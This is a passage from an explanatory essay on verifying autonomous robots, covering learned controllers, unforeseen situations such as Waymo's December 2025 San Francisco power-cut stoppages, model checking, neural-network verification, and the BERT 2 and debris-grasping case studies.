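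These studies show that broad training beats narrow training, but none included a hand-written controller, so they do not show how either compares with rules. Learning is probably the better approach for picking up arbitrary objects in arbitrary kitchens, since programmers would struggle even to define what a cup looks like. But an engineer who has to vouch for the robot needs to know which conditions it can handle. After broad training, the engineer knows which conditions the developers varied, but not exactly which others the robot handles better as a result. The required reliability is also far higher than these scores. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

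### Controllers that keep learning

The controllers in these tests were all frozen. A frozen controller can fail in an unfamiliar room, but a second robot with the same parameters and inputs would fail in the same way, apart from any deliberate randomness and the timing effects already described. Engineers can therefore investigate a failure and add the case to their tests.

Winfield's objection that learning invalidates a certificate is especially serious for a neural network that keeps learning while in use. Its actions all depend on the same parameters, so an update meant to improve one skill can change the others.

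The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* show how an unchanged average can hide changes in performance under particular conditions. On one group of tasks, when something blocked the camera's view, the version with varied training succeeded 65.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for the original. Under another change to the surroundings, it succeeded 55.0 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for the original. Chance may account for part of these differences, but an engineer who had approved the original for the second condition could not assume that the approval also covered the new version.

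A company can collect recordings from its robots, retrain the controller centrally and repeat the tests before it releases each new version. The controller then stays fixed until the next release. If the robot instead updates itself in a customer's kitchen, nobody has tested the version that is running. Its new training data also come from wherever it works. A delivery robot that spends a winter on an empty campus gets few new examples of children, and further training on the campus data could make it worse at avoiding them.

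Even if engineers freeze a learned controller after testing, the rest of the robot keeps changing, so some of the test evidence stops applying. The faults that Cui and colleagues studied include ordinary wear and knocks, and even faults at the second level of severity reduced average success from 93.2 to 84.5 per cent. A robot that could adjust to a worn gripper might behave more like the machine that engineers tested. Control engineers have long built adaptive controllers for this purpose. El Mabsout describes these controllers as updating their model of the machine while it runs. Such a controller may adjust only a few quantities with a known physical meaning, such as the weight of a load, and engineers can decide in advance how much each may change. They have no such physical guide for setting limits on the billions of parameters in a vision-language-action model.

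## Why designers cannot list every situation a robot will meet

Training a controller on more varied conditions helps mainly with the kinds of variation that its developers thought of including. Developers cannot list every situation that a robot working among the public will meet, so they cannot train or program it for each one. They fail to imagine some situations, and they miss others because they have not worked out what happens when familiar conditions combine. For example, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, driverless taxis stood in the streets and held up an ambulance, even though their designers had planned for dark traffic lights.

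### New things, new places and new combinations

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that an engineer clearly cannot predict every condition and event that an autonomous system may encounter. They base this mainly on three premises.

One reason designers cannot list every situation is that new things keep appearing. A robot that stays in service for ten years will meet vehicles and tools that nobody had invented when its designers finished work. Updates help only partly, because makers may not supply them and owners may not install them. The problem is smaller for a company such as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi business, which can update its whole fleet, but even its cars will often meet something new before anyone knows that an update is needed.

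Successful robots also spread to places and uses that their designers did not know. Waymo's cars now work in 15 American cities, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), they keep meeting situations they "have no script to handle". An expert quoted in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* expects companies to find more such situations as they expand. This spread is partly a choice, since a company can decline to expand.

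The remaining premise is that unlikely events can happen together, in more combinations than even the best testing and verification tools can analyse.

They add that developers leave out some unlikely events on purpose, to save time and money, and rely on people nearby to cope. Attackers also look for the situations that developers did not prepare for, so a condition that would almost never arise by chance can become common once somebody profits from it.

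No list is complete, but a robot may still do the right thing in a situation missing from the list, and Marron and colleagues believe that a well-designed robot often can. Most combinations are harmless. For example, a robot that copes with rain and with dogs usually needs no special instructions for a dog in the rain.

### Fifty rare conditions

Suppose engineers have identified 50 rare conditions, such as fog, a fallen branch or a police officer directing traffic. Each is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them are present at a given moment is:

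P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways of choosing k conditions from 50.

| Conditions present at once | Share of the time | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 1 |
| One | 30.6% | 50 |
| Two | 7.6% | 1,225 |
| Three | 1.2% | 19,600 |
| Four or more | 0.2% | about 10¹⁵ |

Two or more rare conditions therefore coincide about 9 per cent of the time, or roughly two hours a day for a robot that runs continuously. Yet any particular pair is present for less than an hour a year, and any particular triple for about half a minute. Engineers who test a robot for a year will often see rare conditions coincide, but will miss many of the pairs and nearly all of the triples. A fleet of 1,000 robots would spend a combined total of almost nine hours a year in each triple, so its customers are likely to meet combinations that the engineers never saw.

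Real conditions are seldom independent. If fog and ice are each present 1 per cent of the time and are independent, they coincide 0.01 per cent of the time. If ice is present during half of all fog, they coincide 0.5 per cent of the time, 50 times as often.

Dependence between conditions mainly affects how often many of them occur together. It can make smaller coincidences less frequent. If all 50 conditions had the same single cause, two or more would coincide only 1 per cent of the time instead of 9, but all 50 would then occur at once. If the conditions were independent, ten or more would occur together about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the time, which an engineer could reasonably ignore. If one cause produces ten of them and is present 0.1 per cent of the time, ten or more occur together at least that often, which is more than ten million times as often as if they were independent. Multiplying separate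 frequencies is therefore most misleading for the worst cases, such as the loss of power in both engines of Flight 038.

### What a model cannot contain

Engineers may know about a condition without knowing how often it occurs. For example, they may lack good figures for how often a mattress lies on a motorway, but they can simulate mattresses at several frequencies and correct their estimate as reports come in. They cannot do this for a condition that nobody has thought of, and more data of the same sort may not help.

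In the control loop described earlier, w stood for everything the surroundings contribute. A simulator draws values of w from a set W that its designers define. Running it a million times explores W more thoroughly but adds nothing to W. If the designers included rain, dogs and cyclists but not electric scooters, the simulator can generate a dog chasing a cyclist in the rain, but it will never generate a scooter. They could add an entry called "something else" and guess its probability, but they would also have to specify what it looks like to a camera and how it moves, which nobody can do. Leahy and colleagues conclude that modelling the unknown parts of an environment is inherently impossible, which leaves designers relying on their expectations about what could happen.

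Gaps in the designers' list matter less when its categories are broad. A rule for "any solid object in the path" lets a robot avoid scooters, sofas and objects that nobody has invented yet. But broad categories lose detail. Marron and colleagues describe a factory delivery vehicle whose route is blocked by a large unknown object, which may be only an empty cardboard box. A vehicle with no finer category than "obstacle" will stop for a box that it could have pushed aside.

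Marron and colleagues also define an event as unexpected for the system itself if the system has no representation of that kind of event, or has one but cannot match the event to it at the time. By this definition, a flooded road can be unexpected for a robot whose software misclassifies the water as wet asphalt, even if its designers thought about floods at length.

### Surroundings that respond to the robot

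Even a complete list would go out of date, because a robot's arrival changes how people behave. In *Autonomics*, an early version of a paper on engineering autonomous systems, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) suggest that drivers and pedestrians may keep further away from robots than from other people, or may take more liberties with them. They also expect some people to search systematically for ways to make a robot misbehave.

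As an illustration, suppose pedestrians step out in front of one car in 1,000, and a driverless car fails to stop for one such pedestrian in 10,000. It will then hit somebody once in 10 million encounters. If people learn that the car nearly always stops, and begin to step out in front of one car in 100, the rate rises to one in a million, although the car has not changed. The test results were correct for how pedestrians behaved at the time, but pedestrians changed their behaviour because the car performed well.

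Other robots also respond to a robot's movements. Two identical delivery robots that meet in a corridor may both move to the side with more room, block each other again, and both move back, even though each can cope with a stationary trolley. Reid makes the general point in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments* that interactions between controllers create the problem the controllers are meant to solve. Engineers will not find such a problem by testing a robot alone, and if they test it against copies of itself, they may still miss what happens when it meets a competitor's machine.

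### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo described the power cut in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and more fully in a reply filed with California's utilities regulator on 30 January (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from a human remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the reply. The company introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

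On 20 December a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo detected some unlit traffic signals as early as noon, and for several hours its cars crossed those junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for help rose well above the normal number, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm the company suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or recall them to their depots.

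Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the car after the others. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 such cases in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, its summary of a public hearing in March. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total does not measure the effect of the dark signals alone. Its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

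The city's transport agency gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews at two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its staff do not keep records for judging driverless cars, that it probably missed many incidents, and that it cannot easily separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

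The power cut created several conditions at once. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), it disabled mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo's depots also lost power, so the company had begun recalling some cars by about 3 pm. A passenger told The Drive that many people were crossing the streets because there were no lights, and guessed that the car didn't know what to do. Stationary taxis then became obstacles for other traffic, including other taxis.

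The power cut also affected hundreds of cars at once, which probably did the most damage. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If 800 cars each needed an assistant 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, about eight would need one at a typical moment, and there would almost never be more than 20 needing one at once. If a power cut raised the figure to 10 per cent for every car, about 80 would need an assistant at once. Seventy assistants could not keep up, even if they had no other cities to look after. Waymo has not published the actual rates, and at the hearing it declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars.

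Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests. At the hearing, the company described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a way to decide which problems to handle first.

Waymo called the event "a novel challenge". The city replied that everyone knows power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will happen, whatever companies call them. The city's argument is stronger. Waymo had foreseen dark signals and large numbers of cars, and a calculation like the one above would have shown that the two together might overwhelm the assistants. A partial warning came six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. The case is therefore good evidence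 that designers can fail to prepare for combinations of conditions they have foreseen separately, but it isn't evidence about conditions that nobody could have imagined.

### Narrowing the operating domain

A company that cannot list every situation its robots will meet can restrict them to places and conditions it understands. Factories do this successfully, and regulators can require it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department cited the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones, including an incident in which three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo noted that this incident involved no injuries or collisions. The restriction covers every freeway because construction can appear on any of them, but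 it does not address construction on ordinary streets.

Restrictions on conditions are harder to enforce than restrictions on place. A car can check its position against a map, but conditions can change while a robot is working. A rule against operating in power cuts would not have kept the San Francisco cars off the street, because the power failed while they were carrying passengers. Waymo did not cancel those trips at once, because its policy was to get passengers safely to their destinations. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended the service. Designers therefore still have to plan for some of the situations that a restriction was supposed to exclude, because a robot may spend time outside its operating domain while it is trying to leave them.

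Advance warning helps but may not be enough. Heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, and Waymo paused its service after several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

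The power cut also exposed a gap in how people define operating domains, which usually cover only what surrounds one vehicle. Designers had provided for cars stopping at dark signals, and nothing at the junction necessarily put a stopped car outside its domain. The queue for assistants was abnormally long, but that was a property of the whole service. Leahy and colleagues ask for methods to distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong. Here the model seems to have been wrong, because it left out the length of the queue, on which every car's safe behaviour depended.

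### General reactions to the unexpected

Marron and colleagues would rather give robots reactions that do not depend on identifying the situation. One of their rules is "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Designers would separately define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, for example, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor would stop. Other suggestions include examining an unknown object, copying what others do, looking up information during a journey, and contacting a person. Marron and colleagues illustrate copying with drivers in Japan who turned round during the 2011 tsunami, some probably only because the cars ahead had turned.

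Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) argue in *Autonomics* that robots' reactions to unforeseen situations need a common engineering foundation, which they call autonomics. They do not think more sensors, logic and test cases will be enough. Even for a robot that only parks cars, a customer could fairly ask whether it would notice a child left in a car or a dog under it, and what the robot would do if somebody chased it, shouting. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they also say that many of the difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning.

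The power cut supports this last claim. According to Waymo, the cars recognised most dark traffic signals, and the trouble came from a policy about when to wait for a person. The power cut gives less support to the idea of general reactions. The cars already behaved cautiously and contacted a person, and when hundreds did so together they blocked the streets. Marron and colleagues list questions that designers should settle about requests for help, such as whom to contact, what skills that person needs, and whether the person should be nearby or at a control centre, but they do not include how many robots might need help at the same time. Stopping is not always safe, and a reaction that is sensible for one robot can be harmful when a whole fleet does it.

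Some of their other suggestions would probably have helped. One was to supply information during the journey, as Waymo's new way of marking a blacked-out region does. Copying human drivers might have got more cars across junctions without a request, but police were directing traffic at some of them, and a taxi that followed a driver past a police officer's signal would have done worse than one that waited. Designers must still decide in advance when a robot should use a general reaction, or leave that judgement to a learned controller with the weaknesses already described.

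### Whether any robot yet deserves the name

Reid, a scientist at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argues that the number of deployable systems that deserve to be called autonomous is "precisely zero". For Reid, a machine is autonomous only to the extent that it can cope with unpredicted and unpredictable situations in unstructured, contested environments. Reid considers the systems people call autonomous merely automated, since they work only while reality matches the expectations built into them. Developers who add one case after another will never have enough. Reid draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea that some uncertainty cannot be reduced to chance, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen.

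The San Francisco cars give Reid some support, because they relied on people for reassurance at junctions and this arrangement failed in conditions the company had not planned for. But Reid defines autonomy as a matter of extent, so a count of zero autonomous machines requires a threshold, which Reid does not state. The cars surely had some ability to cope, since they handled thousands of dark signals, crowds and broken routines before the queue built up. Reid is also concerned with war, in which an enemy actively tries to make the machine's predictions fail. Refusing to call Waymo's cars autonomous would not have freed the ambulance, and they are autonomous by the definition used here, which requires little human intervention rather than none.

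Reid advises an agent to protect itself first against outcomes it cannot accept, then to risk only what it can accept losing when it pursues opportunities, and to keep looking for evidence that the protection is failing. This advice is useful because it does not require anyone to predict which event will cause the trouble. A robot taxi operator following it would treat blocking emergency vehicles as the outcome to prevent, and would keep enough staff and recovery crews in reserve to prevent it, whatever had stopped the cars.

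Waymo's changes fit this advice only in part. Marking blacked-out regions adds one more case to the list. The alert is closer to what Reid recommends, because it detects trouble from its effects on the fleet, but according to the company's description, it counts only requests about dark signals. The flood eleven months later stopped cars for another reason. An alarm based on the number of cars standing in traffic could have responded to both events even if its designers had thought of neither, although people would still have had to work out how to get the cars off the street.

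## What mathematical proof can show about a robot

Designers cannot list every situation that a robot will meet, but they can sometimes prove that it has a property in every situation that a written description allows. Engineers call this description a model. It may be a table of states, a set of equations or the text of a program. They write the claim as:

M ⊨ φ

A proof that the model M satisfies the requirement φ covers every run of M. There can be infinitely many runs, which no amount of testing could cover, but the proof establishes nothing about a robot that behaves differently from M. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers often cannot verify a complex system directly, so they verify a simplified model and have to make sure that it keeps the characteristics that matter to the requirement. The undecidability theorems rule out a single method that works for all controllers, but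 they do not rule out a proof about a particular controller.

### Checking every state on a grid

Suppose a delivery robot works on a floor divided into a 10 by 10 grid of cells. It faces one of four directions, and its battery has 21 levels, from 0 to 20. A model of this robot therefore has 10 × 10 × 4 × 21 = 8,400 states. At each step the robot drives forward one cell, turns or waits.

A program called a model checker begins with the permitted starting states, adds every state the robot can reach from them in one step, and repeats this until no new states appear. If none of these states breaks a requirement, the requirement holds for runs of any length. If one does, the checker outputs the steps that led to it, called a counterexample. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, contrast this exhaustive search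 with simulation, which only samples the possible runs.

Adding a person who may stand in any of the 100 cells raises the number of states to 840,000, and adding a second person raises it to 84 million. With ten people there would be about 8 × 10²³ states, far too many to list.

People also make it harder to state what the proof assumes. A requirement might be that the robot never enters a person's cell. If the model allows a person to be anywhere at the next step, a person may appear in the cell the robot is driving into, so only a controller that never drives forward can meet the requirement. To prove anything useful, the engineer has to assume something about how people move.

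If a person moves at most one cell per step (up, down, left or right) while the robot makes its own move, the controller can be programmed to drive forward only when the cell ahead is at least two cells from every person. Nobody can cover that distance in one step, so the robot never enters an occupied cell. But if people can run two cells per step, the checker will find a counterexample. The robot is in column 3 facing east, and a person stands in column 6 of the same row. Column 4 is two cells from the person, so the robot drives into it, and the person runs into it in the same step.

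Even if people walk slowly, the proof does not rule out a person walking into a stationary robot. The robot therefore fails a different requirement, that it never share a cell with a person. The model also assumes that the robot knows where everyone is.

### Proving without a list

Engineers have several ways to avoid listing every state. Because the driving rule doesn't depend on the battery, they can leave the battery out of the model, which reduces 84 million states to 4 million. They can also use a symbolic model checker, which stores formulas that describe whole sets of states. For example, "the robot is in the top row and the battery is not empty" describes 800 states of the robot.

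Simplifying a model is safe for a requirement that something never happens, if the simplification only adds possible behaviour. For example, a robot modelled without its battery limits can drive further than the real one, so a proof that it never enters an occupied cell also covers the real robot. However, a counterexample may be a false alarm if it needs more driving than the real battery allows.

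The argument about the two steps also never used the size of the floor or the number of people, so it holds for any floor and any crowd. Theorem proving works with arguments of this kind. The engineer typically supplies the model, the requirement and an invariant I, which is a statement that stays true throughout a run, and a program checks three things:

- I is true in every starting state.
- If I is true before a step, it is true after the step.
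- Whenever I is true, the requirement is true.

Proving that an invariant holds at the start, and that every step preserves it, covers runs of every length without checking individual states. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists examples, including the navigation of a ground vehicle and the control algorithms of surgical robots. Usually a person has to find the invariant, which takes skill, and failing to find one does not show that the robot is unsafe.

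### Enclosing every possible motion

Real robots move continuously rather than from cell to cell. For this kind of motion, engineers can use reachability analysis, which computes a region containing every state the robot could reach, given the equations of motion, a set of starting states and limits on the disturbances.

Suppose a robot starts between 0 and 0.1 metres along a corridor, drives at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second, and brakes after two seconds. It begins to brake somewhere between 1.8 and 2.3 metres. If the brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second, it needs at most 1.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 0.15 metres to stop, so it always stops by about 2.45 metres. It therefore cannot reach a person standing at 2.5 metres in any of the infinitely many runs that fit this description. But if a wet floor halves the braking, the robot can reach 2.6 metres.

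Exact regions are hard to compute when the motion is more complicated. Tools therefore enclose the possible states in simple shapes, such as boxes, and move these forward in short time steps. The enclosure contains every state the robot can reach and usually some it cannot. If the enclosure stays clear of the person, so does the robot, but if it touches the person, the result is inconclusive and the engineer can try again with smaller shapes. Chaos limits how far ahead the method is useful, because it stretches the enclosure as it magnifies a small measurement error.

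Luckcuck and colleagues cite a use of reachability analysis in which a wrong-way driver threatens two autonomous cars on a three-lane road, where a few seconds of certainty are valuable.

The corridor robot is what engineers call a hybrid system, because it switches between driving and braking and moves continuously in between. Whether a hybrid system can *ever* reach a forbidden state is decidable if its only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed, and if the controller can only compare them with fixed numbers and reset them to zero. The question becomes undecidable in general once clocks can also pause and resume. A record of how long a motor has been running is such a clock, since it pauses whenever the robot stands still. Paused clocks can store the two numbers of a two-counter machine, much as the gaps between the forty-two robots on a ring did. Reachability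 tools avoid this problem by checking only a limited period of time and sometimes giving no definite answer.

### Calculating a probability

Some requirements allow a certain number of failures. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a stated outcome is, using a model in which every change of state has a probability or a rate.

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) models robots as continuous-time Markov chains. In such a model, if the rates of all the changes out of the robot's present state add up to q, the probability that it leaves that state within time t is 1 − e^(−qt). If an underwater robot can fail in only one way, at a rate of 0.01 per hour, it completes a ten-hour mission with probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent. If the true rate is 0.03 per hour, the probability is 74.1 per cent. The calculation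 is correct in both cases, but its result is true of the robot only if the rate used is accurate.

Zhao and colleagues warn that such errors can grow during verification and lead a robot to make bad decisions. They update the rate as evidence arrives. If λ₀ is the original estimate, and engineers trust it as much as t₀ hours of observation, then after n failures in t further hours the new estimate is:

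λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

If the original estimate of the failure rate is 0.01 and carries the same weight as 100 hours of data, three failures in the next 100 hours raise the estimate to 0.02 and lower the calculated chance of completing the mission to 81.9 per cent. This method works poorly for disasters that have never happened, because the result depends heavily on the original guess. Zhao and colleagues ask experts only for rough bounds in these cases and calculate the range of rates that fits them. The checker then outputs a range of probabilities, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure when nobody knows the rate.

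### What engineers can prove about a neural network

A learned controller has no readable rules, but it is still a formula. Engineers can use neural-network verification to try to prove that a trained network's outputs stay within stated bounds for every input in a given region.

A very small network shows how this works. From an input x between 0.4 and 0.6, it computes a = max(0, 2x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 2x − 0.3), and outputs b − a. The output must never be negative. Over this region a lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and b between 0.5 and 0.9, so b − a is at least 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it doesn't account for a and b rising together. The tool therefore splits the region at 0.5. In the lower half, a is at most 0.5 and b is at least 0.5. In the upper half, a is at most 0.7 and b is at least 0.7. So b − a is at least 0 in both halves, which proves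 the requirement.

Large networks may need an enormous number of splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest contest between verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered, compared with eight in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some of the 2026 tasks:

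| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A modelled machine that starts within a safe set of states never leaves it |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys given rules over stated ranges of flight conditions |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway by camera | 203,000 | The steering output stays within a stated range |
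| Recognising objects in rooms | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves very slightly |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change |

Various research groups proposed these tasks, and a tool that cannot finish one in time scores nothing for it, so the sizes do not show what the tools verified. In this selection, the smallest networks have the property that is most informative about a machine's behaviour, while the largest network has to satisfy only a property of pixels. Even that network is tiny compared with vision-language-action models with billions of parameters.

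The permitted changes are often tiny too. In the room task, they include camera shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The smallest tilt Fei and colleagues gave the camera of a simulated robot arm was 2 degrees, 8,000 times that rotation.

Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks trained to be easy to verify. One of these labelled 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, a verifier proved that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by any amount up to 2 on a scale of 255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each photograph, and for one network it ran out of time on 14 per cent of them.

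The verifiers can be wrong. The contest includes tasks with known answers, and a wrong result loses 150 points while a correct one earns 10. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can change the result for an input very close to the boundary between right and wrong.

### From pixels to pedestrians

Suppose a verifier proves, for each of 10,000 photographs of pedestrians, that a network will still detect the pedestrian if no colour value changes by more than 2. The proof covers only those photographs and images almost identical to them, so it doesn't cover a new scene in which a van half hides a pedestrian. To prove that the network "recognises pedestrians", engineers would need a formula for the set of all images that show one, and that formula could largely replace the network. Stability also doesn't guarantee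 correctness. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, a proof that its output doesn't change shows only that it also misses the pedestrian in nearly identical images.

The taxiway task narrows the gap by joining the controller to a second network that generates camera images. The inputs to the combined network are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, instead of thousands of pixels. A verifier can therefore prove something about positions on the taxiway, but only for the images that the second network generates. The proof doesn't show that a real camera would produce similar images.

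Leahy and colleagues use the requirement "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to show that the difficulty extends beyond vision. The robot has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and carry out the decision. Engineers describe these steps in different terms, and a proof about one does not automatically connect with a proof about the next. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, calls for new specification languages for perception, including some that can describe a system as reliable only with some probability and only on data like its training data.

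### A robot that grasps space debris

The same report compares eleven case studies, two of which show how proof works alongside other evidence on a whole robot. One concerns a spacecraft arm that grasps a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pulls it closer. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) verified the arm's software in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), they began the verification when development was almost complete, although engineers ideally use such methods from the start.

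They wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that a tool can translate into logic. For the requirements on two parts of the software, they used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. One part cleans up the depth camera's output, a set of points in space, and the other chooses where to grasp. In Dafny, a programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, and the solver Z3 checks that the code meets this specification. For instance, the clean-up code must receive at least one point and leave at least one, so its output meets the grasping code's requirement of at least one point.

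Dafny proved every property the team specified, but only for a Dafny version of the software. The robot runs Python and uses library functions that Dafny lacks, so the team wrote simplified replacements. To prove that some points always remain, they also added a rule that the depth filter returns the original set if it would otherwise remove every point. The guarantee carries over to the robot only if the Python code does the same. The rule is also an unhelpful way to meet the requirement, because it passes on the points that the filter was meant to remove.

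The team checked eight requirements, most of them about the physical grasp, with runtime monitors, which are programs that check a robot's behaviour against its requirements. Here the monitors read logs after each run. To test them, the team cut the gripper's force from 180 newtons to 40. The motor slipped out of the gripper, and two monitors reported the violation. The test covered only one fault, so it shows that the monitors can work but not how many other faults they would catch.

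The monitors also found two requirements that the robot met in simulation but not on the physical test rig. The arm was supposed to pull the motor between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, but a safety mode stopped it sooner. The required gripping force of 180 newtons was the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. Based on experiments, the team changed the requirements to 0.2–0.5 metres and 100–180 newtons. The requirements now match what the robot can do, but showing whether 100 newtons will hold a real rocket motor in orbit needs evidence from outside the test rig. The changes did not affect the Dafny proofs, which concerned where to grasp and not how hard.

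The team met the requirement that the motor be motionless before contact by never setting it moving, in simulation or on the rig. They did not prove or monitor this requirement. Debris in orbit may well be tumbling, and they acknowledge that a deployed system would need some way to detect whether it is.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

Webster and colleagues studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot holds out a table leg and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. A factory would want at least 95 per cent of handovers to succeed, while 60 per cent would be enough for research.

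The first step was a probabilistic model in the model checker PRISM, which gave a success rate of almost exactly 100 per cent when each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time. A simulator that ran the robot's real code gave 80 per cent, mainly because the simulated robot kept dropping the leg, which the model did not include. Ten volunteers then each tried ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In the other 12, the robot dropped the leg twice, failed to sense the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times.

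The team corrected the model in stages:

| Version of the model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Original estimates for the sensors | 99.999% |
| Failure rates measured in the experiments | 99.999% |
| Each sensor takes only one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| The robot sometimes drops the leg | 88.2% |
| The robot's software sometimes crashes | 88.0% |

Better numbers alone made no visible difference because the model's structure was wrong. It let the sensors retry for up to 100 seconds and treated each attempt as independent. Under that assumption, if all three sensors are right together 90 per cent of the time, the probability of five failures in a row is only about one in 100,000. But real failures tended to persist, because a volunteer who pulled too gently was likely to keep doing so.

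After the team had tuned the simulator as well, it gave 87.8 per cent. Webster and colleagues report the average of the three methods as 87.9 ± 0.1 per cent, which suggests more certainty than they had. The final calculation is essentially a multiplication:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

Nearly all of these numbers come from the same experiments that gave the 88 per cent figure, so the agreement is largely to be expected. A hundred trials alone can only narrow the true rate to between about 80 and 93 per cent. The team learned more from the disagreements, which exposed the dropped legs and the false assumption about repeated readings, than from the final agreement. The motion-planning software also crashed once in 500 simulator runs, a fault the volunteers never saw.

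A corrected model is still useful for working out what to improve. If the robot never missed a person's pull, the same multiplication would give 94.8 per cent, so even a perfect pressure sensor would leave the robot just short of the factory's target.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be valid and still concern the wrong requirement. One of the debris robot's requirements is that the software shall generate "several" candidate grasps. The formal version states only that the number of candidates is at least zero, which is always true, so software that never found a grasp would satisfy it. In the BERT 2 model, a handover was successful once the robot had released the leg, even if the person then dropped it. Provers cannot detect such mistakes because they check only the formal version, so people have to compare that version with what they meant.

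The model can also be wrong in a way that makes a requirement easy to prove. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that BERT 2 never releases the leg when the person is not ready, which is perhaps its most important safety requirement. But the modelled person always cooperated, and the team had set the rate at which sensors wrongly report readiness to zero because the experiments had recorded no such error. The experiments could not have recorded one, because the volunteers were ready in every test. The simulation recorded 53 passes for this requirement, but its check relied on the sensors to determine whether the person was ready, and 53 is also the number of times they failed to recognise a simulated person who was ready. None of the three methods had tested the robot with a person who was not ready.

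Other faults involve details that the model leaves out. BERT 2 was supposed to start each task at restricted speed. The PRISM model contained no speeds or distances, so the team could not state this requirement in it, and adding them might have made the model too large to check. The real robot broke the requirement in 20 of 98 tests.

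## What testing and operating experience can show

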